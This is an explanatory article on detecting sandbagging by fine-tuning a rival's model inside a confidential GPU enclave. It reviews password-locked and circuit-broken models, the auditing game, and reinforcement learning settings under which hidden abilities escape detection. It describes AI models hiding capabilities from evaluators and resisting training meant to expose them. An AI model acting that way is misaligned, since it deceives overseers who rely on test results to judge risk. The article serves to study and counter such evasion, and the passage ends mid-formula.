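# Fine-tuning a rival's AI model inside a confidential GPU enclave to expose hidden capabilities

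## Why evaluators want to train a model they may not hold

Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI models for abilities that could do large-scale harm, such as writing working cyberattacks or helping someone make a pathogen. Developers test their own models, and outside evaluators (nonprofits, companies and government institutes) test some of them too. A test measures what a model does when prompted, which can be less than it is able to do. Getting a model to perform its best on a task is called capability elicitation, and fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, is one of the stronger ways to do it.

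An outsider who wants to fine-tune somebody else's model needs either a copy of the model or the owner's help, and either one reveals one side's secrets to the other. Running the training on hardware that neither side can look into might avoid this. Outsiders have tested models inside such hardware without training them, as in a double-blind pilot described in a later section, and single parties have trained models inside it. As of December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a session that combined the two.

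An evaluator at one AI company might test a rival's new model on 50 cyberattack tasks and find that it completes only 4, fewer than its predecessor did, even though it is excellent at ordinary programming. The model may lack the skill, or it may be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability in a test, because someone trained it to or because it is pursuing some aim. For example, a sandbagging model might multiply long numbers correctly until it reads in its prompt that high scorers will be retrained to remove their arithmetic ability, and then start making mistakes.

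There is some evidence that models hide capabilities during tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists strategic underperformance on capability tests among the behaviours observed in a group of older models that includes OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 where the model speculated that it was being tested. Its rate of covert actions then rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The experiment measured conduct rather than skill, but it still gives evaluators reason to doubt test results.

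More prompting may not show the evaluator whether the model lacks the skill or is hiding it, since a model that hides a skill can keep hiding it. Training might show which is true. If training on a few hundred worked solutions raises the score from 4 to 35, the model probably had the skill already. Researchers have tested this inference on models that show a skill only when the prompt contains a secret password.

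The developer has good reasons not to hand over the model for this. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the London defence think tank RUSI, recall that after Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Design secrets can also leak. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that an evaluator who sees log-probabilities (the odds that the model gives each possible next word) may be able to work out parts of the architecture. An evaluator who reviews several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

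The evaluator also has secrets to protect, though both of these papers deal mostly with what the developer could lose. The evaluator's tasks and worked solutions are useful only as long as the developer has not seen them. A developer who had them could train the next version to fail on those tasks and others like them, so a low score would no longer be evidence that the model lacked the capability. Tasks that enter the training data by accident can also make a score misleading, by raising it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern when it calls for audit criteria that companies cannot game. Some of the material, such as a file of worked cyberattacks, is also dangerous in itself, and the evaluator should not leave it on another company's servers.

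### Basic concepts

A model's weights are the numbers that turn its input into its output. If a toy model predicts the price of a house as 3,000 times the floor area plus 20,000, its weights are 3,000 and 20,000, and whoever has those two numbers has the model. A large language model has billions of weights, mostly in rectangular tables called matrices.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights so that it imitates demonstrations, which are worked answers to tasks. An evaluator might pair each of a hundred faulty programs with an expert's repair and train the model until it is more likely to produce similar repairs. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to score answers instead of the answers themselves. The model might attempt each repair twenty times while a program checks which attempts run correctly, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. The evaluator's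 main secret is therefore the demonstrations in SFT, and the tasks and scoring program in RL.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) is a small set of added weights that the evaluator trains while the model's own weights stay fixed. For one weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the evaluator picks, and the adapter has r × (d + k) numbers to train. For a W of 8,192 by 8,192 at rank 16, B and A hold 131,072 numbers each, 262,144 together, against 67.1 million in W itself. That is one trained number for every 256 fixed ones. At two bytes per number the adapter for this matrix takes up about half a megabyte and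 W about 134. A whole model has many such matrices, so a real adapter is larger, but it stays tiny beside the model and is correspondingly easy to carry off.

Even a small fine-tune can have a large effect. Hurel and colleagues cite, among other evidence for the dangers of fine-tuning, an experiment in which LoRA training undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta.

An enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a machine that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator who copies it gets only scrambled bytes. The host is the party that runs the enclave's machines, and may be the developer, the evaluator or a cloud company.

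Attestation lets outsiders check which software the enclave has loaded, using a report signed by the hardware. Before sending its data, the evaluator compares the digital fingerprint in the report with that of the training program both sides agreed on. If somebody has added one line that copies the demonstrations to a disk, the fingerprints don't match, and the evaluator withholds its data.

Model training runs on GPUs, which an ordinary enclave does not cover. A confidential GPU can join an enclave and exchange encrypted data with its processor, so a host who taps the connection between the two chips cannot read the demonstrations sent across it.

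### What access outside evaluators have now

Charnock and colleagues sort evaluators' access into three levels, partly to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Hurel and colleagues use the same levels in the RUSI report. That report draws on workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists, and had Google's support.

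| Level | What the evaluator can do | Training |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model and read its answers; in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, also read its raw reasoning and try versions without safety training | None |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see log-probabilities and change how the model picks its words | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data |
| AL3, white-box | Also see and change the model's internal states | Fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function; in the RUSI version, full write access to the model |

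Custom fine-tuning thus falls at AL2 in both papers. The summary by Charnock and colleagues mentions it among white-box methods, but the detailed tables reserve AL3 for training with a custom loss function, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. Those tables have no entry for RL with an evaluator's own scoring program, which probably belongs nearer to AL3 because the scorer determines what the training rewards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, likewise class comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning as light-grey-box work. They also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the evaluator can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. An enclave session would aim at something close to that.

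The middle level of access still gets high risk ratings. Hurel and colleagues judge the ability to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, to be the riskiest kind of access. They rate it high for tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, weaponisation and access that outlasts the agreed period. They rate it medium for theft of the model, but rate the ability to read the weights high. They call these ratings indicative, but the difference is useful here because a session that permits training and forbids reading the weights would remove the access they link most closely to theft. Their suggested controls include enclaves and sandboxed fine-tuning as separate items.

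Most outside evaluators work with less than AL2 access. Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. Some evaluators get more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers). Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, this is still black-box access to the model, although the companies also gave METR a good deal of confidential information. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI, which had allowed supervised fine-tuning on custom datasets by 2023, as a precedent for AL2, and they think the level is "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today". As of January 2026, they knew of no white-box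 pilot by outside evaluators on a closed model.

Evaluators also have little time to prepare demonstrations, train the model, and retrain it if the first run goes wrong. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Apollo Research, which has a stake in the matter as an evaluator, now wants fine-tuning access to be part of the minimum that every outside evaluator receives.

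### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the frontier AI companies promised closer access for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer's own environment. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) summarises the commitment as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. By the end of November Anthropic and OpenAI had both started embedding evaluators, on rather different terms.

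On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reports, in *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, that six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, but can't see user data, legal material or data on the models' architecture. So even the more generous of the two arrangements keeps design secrets from the evaluator.

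OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, with access that its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes as scoped. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to six weeks from early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff may run some of their own tools and evaluations on a handful of models, and they can ask OpenAI for more, which it may refuse. The published terms mention no right to train a model, and OpenAI supplies the on-site devices and infrastructure.

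Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers told the public broadcaster NPR the programme falls far short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published on 28 November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but agreed that the programme falls far short of the pledge. That criticism seems fair on the published terms. But even with full employee-like access, the evaluator with the 50 private cyberattack tasks would have to run them on the developer's machines and trust the developer not to look at them.

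### Who sees what

The other ways to get a fine-tuned model tested each protect at most one side. With weight transfer, the developer sends the evaluator a copy of the model. The evaluator can train it without showing anyone its demonstrations, but the developer can only hope that the evaluator deletes the weights afterwards. A fine-tuning API lets outsiders train a model without receiving it. The weights and the adapter stay on the developer's servers, which is why Charnock and colleagues recommend API access as a safeguard, but the evaluator has to send its demonstrations and test prompts to those servers. If the developer's own staff do the training, they see all the data and choose the settings, so the evaluator cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or the staff put little effort into training it.

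An enclave session has to protect both sides at once, which comes down to two secrecy conditions:

- The developer, and the host if that is somebody else, must not see the evaluator's demonstrations, test tasks or scoring program, and must learn no more about them than the agreed results reveal.
- The evaluator must leave with neither the weights nor the adapter, nor with enough other output to reconstruct them.

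The session is useful only if some results leave the enclave, so the two sides need to agree on a release rule, which sets what may leave and who receives it. The enclave's software enforces this rule. In the cyberattack case, the software might send both parties two numbers, the model's scores before and after training. The adapter is harder to release because it carries traces of the evaluator's data and is also a working modification of the developer's model. Under a strict rule, neither side receives the adapter, and the software deletes it when the session ends.

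## How fine-tuning recovers an ability that a model hides

If training does not improve a suspect model's score, the training may have been too weak. To compare training methods, researchers therefore need models whose hidden abilities they already know, so they hide an ability themselves. Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed one way to do this in a blog post, *Password-locked models*. He trained small models to show a skill only when a password was in the prompt. He pointed out that a company could do the same to its product to pass a regulator's tests. An auditor who could only send queries would have no reliable way to detect this, even with the same interface as the company's own staff.

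### How to lock a model

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked models on several tasks and then tried to unlock them without the password. Others had already recommended fine-tuning in capability tests, but this study supplied the experimental evidence, and later papers use its method as a baseline.

Locking a model takes two sources of answers. The strong answers come from a capable model that the researchers have tuned for the task. The weak ones come from a much worse model, which they have trained to imitate the strong one so that it at least attempts each problem. They then train a fresh copy of the capable model on both kinds of answer at once, using the dataset

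D_lock = {(x, y) : y ∼ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : y ∼ π_strong(x)}

where x is a problem, y is the answer that the model learns to give, and pwd is the password. π_weak(x) and π_strong(x) stand for the answers of the weak and strong models to x, and the ∪ sign joins the two halves into one training set. A sorting problem might appear once on its own, paired with a program that crashes, and once with the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" before and after it, paired with a program that works. That sentence was the study's usual password. In 80% of the weak examples the researchers inserted a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would learn to respond only to the right one.

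The locked model then has two known scores. Its accuracy without the password is the floor, and its accuracy with the password is the ceiling, since the ability is certainly there. If a is accuracy, the share of the hidden performance that some method recovers is

R = (a_after − a_locked) / (a_password − a_locked)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 55% after training, then training has recovered 45 of the 50 points that the password unlocks, so R is 90%. These artificial models are useful because an evaluator of a real model never knows a password, and so can't measure the model's unlocked score.

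Greenblatt and colleagues used four main tasks:

| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Source of weak answers | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH (mathematics problems with written reasoning) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Critiques (explaining what is wrong with a program) | 3,726 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques |
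| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

The researchers split each set of problems into 10% to train the weak model, 40% for the locking, 30% for the unlocking and 20% for the final test. The test problems were therefore new to the model, so it could not raise its score by memorising the demonstrations.

### From one demonstration to several hundred

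On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution carries more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorise. A fifty-line program, for example, shows the model competent work on every line.

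Even a single demonstration involves a lot of training, because the model goes over it between 256 and 1,024 times. The researchers chose the number of passes that gave the best average test score, which probably inflates the results a little. Each run on the long-answer tasks took about an hour on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. A frontier model would need far more hardware, but the demonstrations are few enough for the evaluator's experts to write by hand.

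With good demonstrations, accuracy came close to the ceiling on code, MATH and MMLU. It stayed well below the ceiling on critiques, probably because the strong model had learned to write critiques partly through reinforcement learning and wrote better ones than the reference critiques. Training the locked model on the strong model's own critiques almost closed the gap.

Poor demonstrations limited recovery more than scarce ones did. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own accuracy but often left them far below their full accuracy, however many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this finding to a real evaluation, in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A low score after such training is weaker evidence than it seems that a model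 lacks those skills. An evaluator therefore has good reason to pay for expert demonstrations, which are also the ones it would most want to keep from a rival.

Fine-tuning also restored the hidden ability on problems unlike those in the demonstrations. Training on 512 examples from one branch of mathematics unlocked the other branches, and training on code helped to unlock MATH when both were locked. This worked about as well when each domain had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject. Demonstrations from a domain that the researchers had not locked gave no extra advantage, because the lock had spread to that domain too.

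The evaluator would probably still have to bring at least a few worked cyberattacks into the enclave, because training the rival's model only on harmless programs may not reveal its skill at attacks. In all of these experiments, the model was also underperforming on the kind of problem it was being trained on. The model in the earlier example programs very well and does badly only on cyberattacks, so ordinary programs would give the training no bad behaviour to correct.

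Fine-tuning often makes shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo, so Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether deeper locks could also be removed. They used tiny models of 18 million parameters, which had to apply a chain of simple functions to four digits. They locked some of these models by fine-tuning and trained others with the lock in place from the start. The second group could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as much data. Real sandbagging may be harder to undo than either kind of lock, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models with aims of their own.

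### Scoring answers instead of demonstrating them

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried several forms of reinforcement learning, for skills that a program can score but nobody can demonstrate well. In expert iteration, the locked model writes 640 solutions, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the researchers train the model on the best 64 and start again. Fifty rounds produce 32,000 solutions. In iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation), the model writes two solutions to each problem and the researchers train it to favour the better one. A run took about three GPU-hours, three times as many as a run that used demonstrations.

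Both methods recovered most of the hidden accuracy on code and critiques. They did worse on MATH, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so weak at mathematics that the training had almost no correct solutions to reward. When the researchers locked a model to output random text, reinforcement learning did not recover the hidden ability.

Roger's earlier post, *Password-locked models*, gives a simple example of the same problem. His locked models correctly added six or fewer single-digit numbers, but on longer sums they left out every number after the sixth. Given 2 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 5 + 2 + 6, they would answer 17 instead of 23. They did this so consistently that they seldom gave the right answer, and reinforcement learning barely raised accuracy in any of four runs. Roger thought that with more time and skill, reinforcement learning might work on this task, but he was confident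 that someone could build a similar task on which it would fail.

When Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on a few mediocre solutions before starting reinforcement learning, the models often reached high accuracy in fewer steps. An evaluator with a scoring program should therefore also bring any worked answers it has, even mediocre ones.

### Harder locks

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues took the comparison further in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tested prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal states to push its behaviour in some direction. Prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but steering could not, according to Le, Tan and Williams-King's account of the study in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). Only fine-tuning worked on code generation,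 and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

They also built a harder test model by adding circuit breaking to the password lock. An ordinary lock trains only the model's outputs, while circuit breaking also trains its internal states to differ when the password is missing. The model then tends to produce incoherent text if someone forces it to answer without the password, but the password still brings out the hidden ability.

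Two papers from 2026 tested fine-tuning on both kinds of lock, with rather different results. Le and colleagues made eleven ordinary locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden accuracy on multiple-choice questions. (A figure above 100% means that the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the locked model did with the password.) These locks were fairly light, made with LoRA on 160 to 240 questions. On their own circuit-broken model, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although the model scored almost as well as the original when given the password.

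Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, worked with the locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. They report the accuracy (in %) that each method reached without the password:

| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
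|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the ordinary locks, fine-tuning did far worse than simple prompting, which seems to contradict both earlier studies. The number of demonstrations probably explains most of the discrepancy. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred on multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiments and apparently here too. Niyigaba and colleagues also chose their training settings on a different set of questions. The low scores therefore show the risk of hurried fine-tuning more than a weakness of fine-tuning in general.

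The circuit-broken results are harder to reconcile. Full fine-tuning brought the base model to 58.4%, about as high as any method did, but left the chat model at 29.4%. Le and colleagues recovered almost nothing from their own version. The papers used different copies and settings, so it is unclear how much protection circuit breaking gives. Still, it seems clear that a developer could hide an ability in a way that makes an evaluator's work considerably harder than an ordinary password lock does.

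Both papers also propose alternatives to fine-tuning. Le and colleagues revive steering in a method called reference-grafting. They compare the internal states of a model when it is honest and when it is sandbagging, find the direction v in which the two differ, and replace the model's position along that direction with its honest value t*:

h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the internal state at one layer. In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the honest position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the position about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. This would explain why gentler steering had failed, since a push from −28 to +10 barely changes accuracy. Grafting recovered 94% to 101% on the eleven locked models.

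But to find the honest value, the researchers ran the locked models with the password, which an evaluator doesn't have. A version that never used the password recovered only about 28%. Grafting also failed completely on the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built. Fine-tuning is still the better choice for an evaluator who has demonstrations but no password.

Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information between the words of a text. They mapped which heads vary together when a model is honest and when it sandbags, picked out those that lost the most links within their group, and trained a small correction for those heads alone. For the locked models, they did not use the password. Instead, they started the model's answers for it and used these as a stand-in for honest ones. The method beat full fine-tuning on three of the four models in the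 table, and its results varied much less from run to run. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it requires white-box access.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues trained all the weights of their models. An enclave session could use much less memory if training a LoRA adapter recovers as much of the hidden ability.

Niyigaba and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning. They told three models to underperform, then trained each on four correct demonstrations, five times with each method. On MMLU, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's score rose from 24.3% to an average of 64.9% with LoRA and 68.1% with full fine-tuning. Across the three models and three question sets, LoRA scored lower in eight of nine comparisons, by about 3 points on average. On the locked and circuit-broken models in the table above, LoRA scored higher in three of four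 comparisons.

Differences of this size mean little given how much results vary between runs. With full fine-tuning on four demonstrations, the Qwen3-32B model averaged 77% on school science questions, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Four runs at about 91% and one at about 19% would produce these figures. The untrained model had scored 18%, so one run in five appears to have failed almost completely. An evaluator who trained the model only once could have got that run and concluded that the model knew no science. With sixteen demonstrations, the average rose to 92% and the standard deviation fell to 1 point. Doing several runs with a few more demonstrations would probably help an evaluator more than switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning.

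LoRA is at a clearer disadvantage when a model has to learn something new. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA scored 2.6 to 2.8 points lower than full fine-tuning when models learned from thousands of examples to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports that LoRA failed to teach models multi-step procedures for tasks such as handling travel and insurance enquiries, and argues that longer training would not have helped.

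It makes sense that unlocking an ability would take less training than teaching a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) separates fine-tuning that elicits an ability from fine-tuning that puts new information into the weights. If the ability is already there, the training may only need to flip something like the switch that Le and colleagues found in their locked models. Small changes can have large effects even in ordinary fine-tuning. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that training just 200 numbers was enough to bring RoBERTa, an early language model, to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task. *Password-locked models* suggests that limited capacity could even be an advantage, because a restricted form of LoRA might unlock old skills without teaching many new ones.

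LoRA is therefore a sensible default for an enclave session. The evidence is limited, because the comparisons on sandbagging models all use multiple-choice questions, while an evaluator of cyberattack skills would mostly test long answers.

### A learning curve

An evaluator can learn more by testing the model after training on increasing numbers of demonstrations than by looking only at a final score. For example, Niyigaba and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B scored 27.3% on MMLU when told to underperform. Full fine-tuning raised its score to 63.6% with four demonstrations, 66.0% with eight and 73.8% with sixteen. This model was only following an instruction, and a trained lock on multiple-choice questions usually takes longer to undo.

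The numbers in the next table are invented, but they follow the pattern that Greenblatt and colleagues found. One locked model repairs faulty programs, and the other answers four-option multiple-choice questions. R is the share of hidden performance that fine-tuning recovers.

| Demonstrations | Program repair: accuracy | R | Multiple choice: accuracy | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
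| 1 | 54% | 72% | 27% | 5% |
| 16 | 68% | 94% | 41% | 40% |
| 256 | 70% | 97% | 61% | 90% |
| With the password | 72% | 100% | 65% | 100% |

A real evaluator would see the accuracy columns without the last row, but could still interpret the program-repair curve easily. Accuracy jumps from 8% to 54% after a single demonstration. One worked repair cannot contain the knowledge needed to fix dozens of unrelated programs, so the model could already do most of this work. The curve then flattens, which suggests that little hidden ability remains.

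The multiple-choice curve is more misleading. After one demonstration, the model still appears not to know the answers. An evaluator who stopped at sixteen demonstrations would measure 41% accuracy and miss more than half of the hidden ability.

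## When fine-tuning misses a hidden ability or teaches a new one

According to Niyigaba and colleagues, training on a few correct demonstrations is still the most widely used way to bring out hidden abilities. But it can mislead an evaluator, because it may fail to reveal a hidden ability or may teach the model a new one.

### The auditing game

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published an experiment on whether evaluators can tell a sandbagging model from an honest one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and chose the tests. The blue team had to work out which models sandbagged and on which tests.

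The teams first played an easy trial game, in which the blue team had 40 person-hours. They then played a harder game with five new models. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study these models without training them, and another 80 in which it could also train them on up to sixteen worked answers from the tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the answers, in place of the human experts a real evaluator might hire.

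To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50%. It also had to back each accusation with evidence that the referee found clear. It could compare the suspects with one small model that it knew to be honest, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but not with each other or with the models they came from.

The red team had password-locked both sandbagging models, which came from Meta's larger Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string in a computer system.

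The three honest models were called Baobab, Maple and Yew. The red team gave two of them harmless oddities to attract suspicion. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model, padded to look larger with layers that did nothing.

Without training, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It gave all three honest models a probability above 90% of hiding capabilities, and Cedar was the only model it would have deployed. The team suspected Yew because it performed worse than they expected for its apparent size. The rules rewarded confident answers, which probably exaggerated the probabilities somewhat, but the team also ranked the models poorly.

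In the training phase, the blue team looked for a question that Claude Opus reliably solved and the suspect reliably failed. It trained the suspect on Opus's answer for up to 64 passes and kept the version that scored best on the test. Cedar improved so much that the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team lowered its estimate for Maple from 91% to 49%, just inside the limit.

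That made two correct classifications out of five, because the team also lowered its estimate for Oak from 93% to 49%. It had run out of time to set up training on tasks that use tools, and training Oak on other tests had not improved its hacking. The researchers ran the missing experiments after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The table gives scores (in %) before and after training on one demonstration from the same test. A dash marks a combination not included in the game.

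| Model | Sandbagging? | Reasoning | Science questions | Hacking exercises | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, broadly | 75 → 92 | 37 → 54 | 31 → 59 | 59 → 100 |
| Oak | Only on hacking | 80 → 87 | 49 → 54 | 28 → 64 | – |
| Baobab | No | 92 → 92 | 55 → 65 | – | 28 → 98 |
| Maple | No | 91 → 91 | 49 → 54 | – | 5 → 59 |
| Yew | No | 63 → 69 | 26 → 35 | 18 → 25 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unmodified | No | 89 → 91 | 50 → 55 | 57 → 63 | 100 → 100 |

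One correct demonstration of the right task fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. But it also improved honest models, and the blue team remained suspicious of Baobab because it gained 10 points on science questions. The procedure favours gains because the researchers tested each model at six points, including once before any training, and kept the best result.

Training on a different task improved Cedar's hacking but not Oak's. A science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, whereas a reasoning demonstration raised Oak's reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking. Such gains were also poor evidence of sandbagging, because a programming demonstration raised the reasoning score of Llama-3.1-8B, an honest model, by 10 points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did.

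The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. After about 4,000 examples the models hardly ever refused, but their scores on most tests had fallen. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, often with examples much closer to the tests.

Oak is the closest match to the rival's model in the running example, and its results strengthen the case for bringing worked examples of cyberattacks into the enclave.

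### Why training can miss an ability

Oak escaped because nobody trained it on the right task in time. An evaluator with more time may still have no good demonstrations. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that supervised fine-tuning does not help a model find anything missing from the demonstrations. For open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to write a good example answer. A reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, may get worse when trained to copy someone else's reasoning.

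Future models could make this harder. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* considers models that reason in very idiosyncratic English, or in internal numbers instead of words, so nobody could write a demonstration for them to imitate. Its test model sandbags only on olympiad mathematics, and the researchers try to recover that ability by training on other problems. Oak's results suggest this will be difficult.

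Reinforcement learning can miss an ability when the model almost never succeeds, as with Roger's locked adding models. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expert-iteration runs described earlier used 640 attempts per round and 32,000 in all. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will produce about six correct answers in the first round. One that succeeds once in 100,000 has less than a 1% chance of producing a correct answer in that round, and about a 27% chance over the whole run.

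The settings also matter. Many forms of reinforcement learning penalise the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. Li and Liu show that if such training works perfectly, the odds of a good answer a against a bad answer b become

q(a)/q(b) = [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] × exp((R_a − R_b)/β)

where p₀ is the probability of an answer before training, q its probability after training, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the good answer starts out 1,000 times rarer than the bad one and earns a reward of 1 instead of 0. With β at 0.2, training multiplies its odds by about 148, so the good answer is still nearly seven times rarer. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, and the good answer becomes 22 times more common. An evaluator who tried only the first setting would probably conclude that the model lacked the skill.

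A developer might also harden a model against further training, for example with circuit breaking. Models might resist reinforcement learning too. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that kept their abilities hidden throughout reinforcement learning, although supervised training on example answers quickly brought the abilities back. Relying on either form of training alone would therefore be unwise.

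*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives two reasons why sandbagging that arises without anyone intending it may be even harder to undo. A locked model has learned a reflex and may have no concept of itself as underperforming, while a model with its own aims could adapt to the evaluator's attempts. But a model that has to work out when to underperform may reveal this in its written reasoning. The study had one blue team and ten models across both games, which is too few to show how often training would catch a real case.

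### When training teaches the ability

A false alarm is most likely when the demonstrations contain enough information for the model to learn the task from scratch. In the auditing game's tic-tac-toe task, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Just putting a winning game in Maple's prompt raised its success rate from 5% to 48%, and the blue team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging. But the gain came partly from copying and partly from learning to use the game's tools correctly.

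In harder cases, a higher score doesn't show whether fine-tuning exposed a hidden ability or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* points out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and that both can improve with more data. Li and Liu use "elicitation" for training that makes a model do more often what it could already do in practice, and "creation" for training that extends what it can do. By their account, neither the size of the gain nor the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning shows which one happened.

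Sampling many answers before training can help show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. If the model solves a problem once in 200 tries, training that makes it succeed half the time has probably just made an existing skill more reliable. But a model that hides an ability well may fail all 200 times, as a model without the ability would, so those failures don't show whether the ability was there before training.

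The excess description length, or EDL, that gives the other paper its title is a more precise measure. It estimates how much useful information a model has absorbed from its training data, in bits:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

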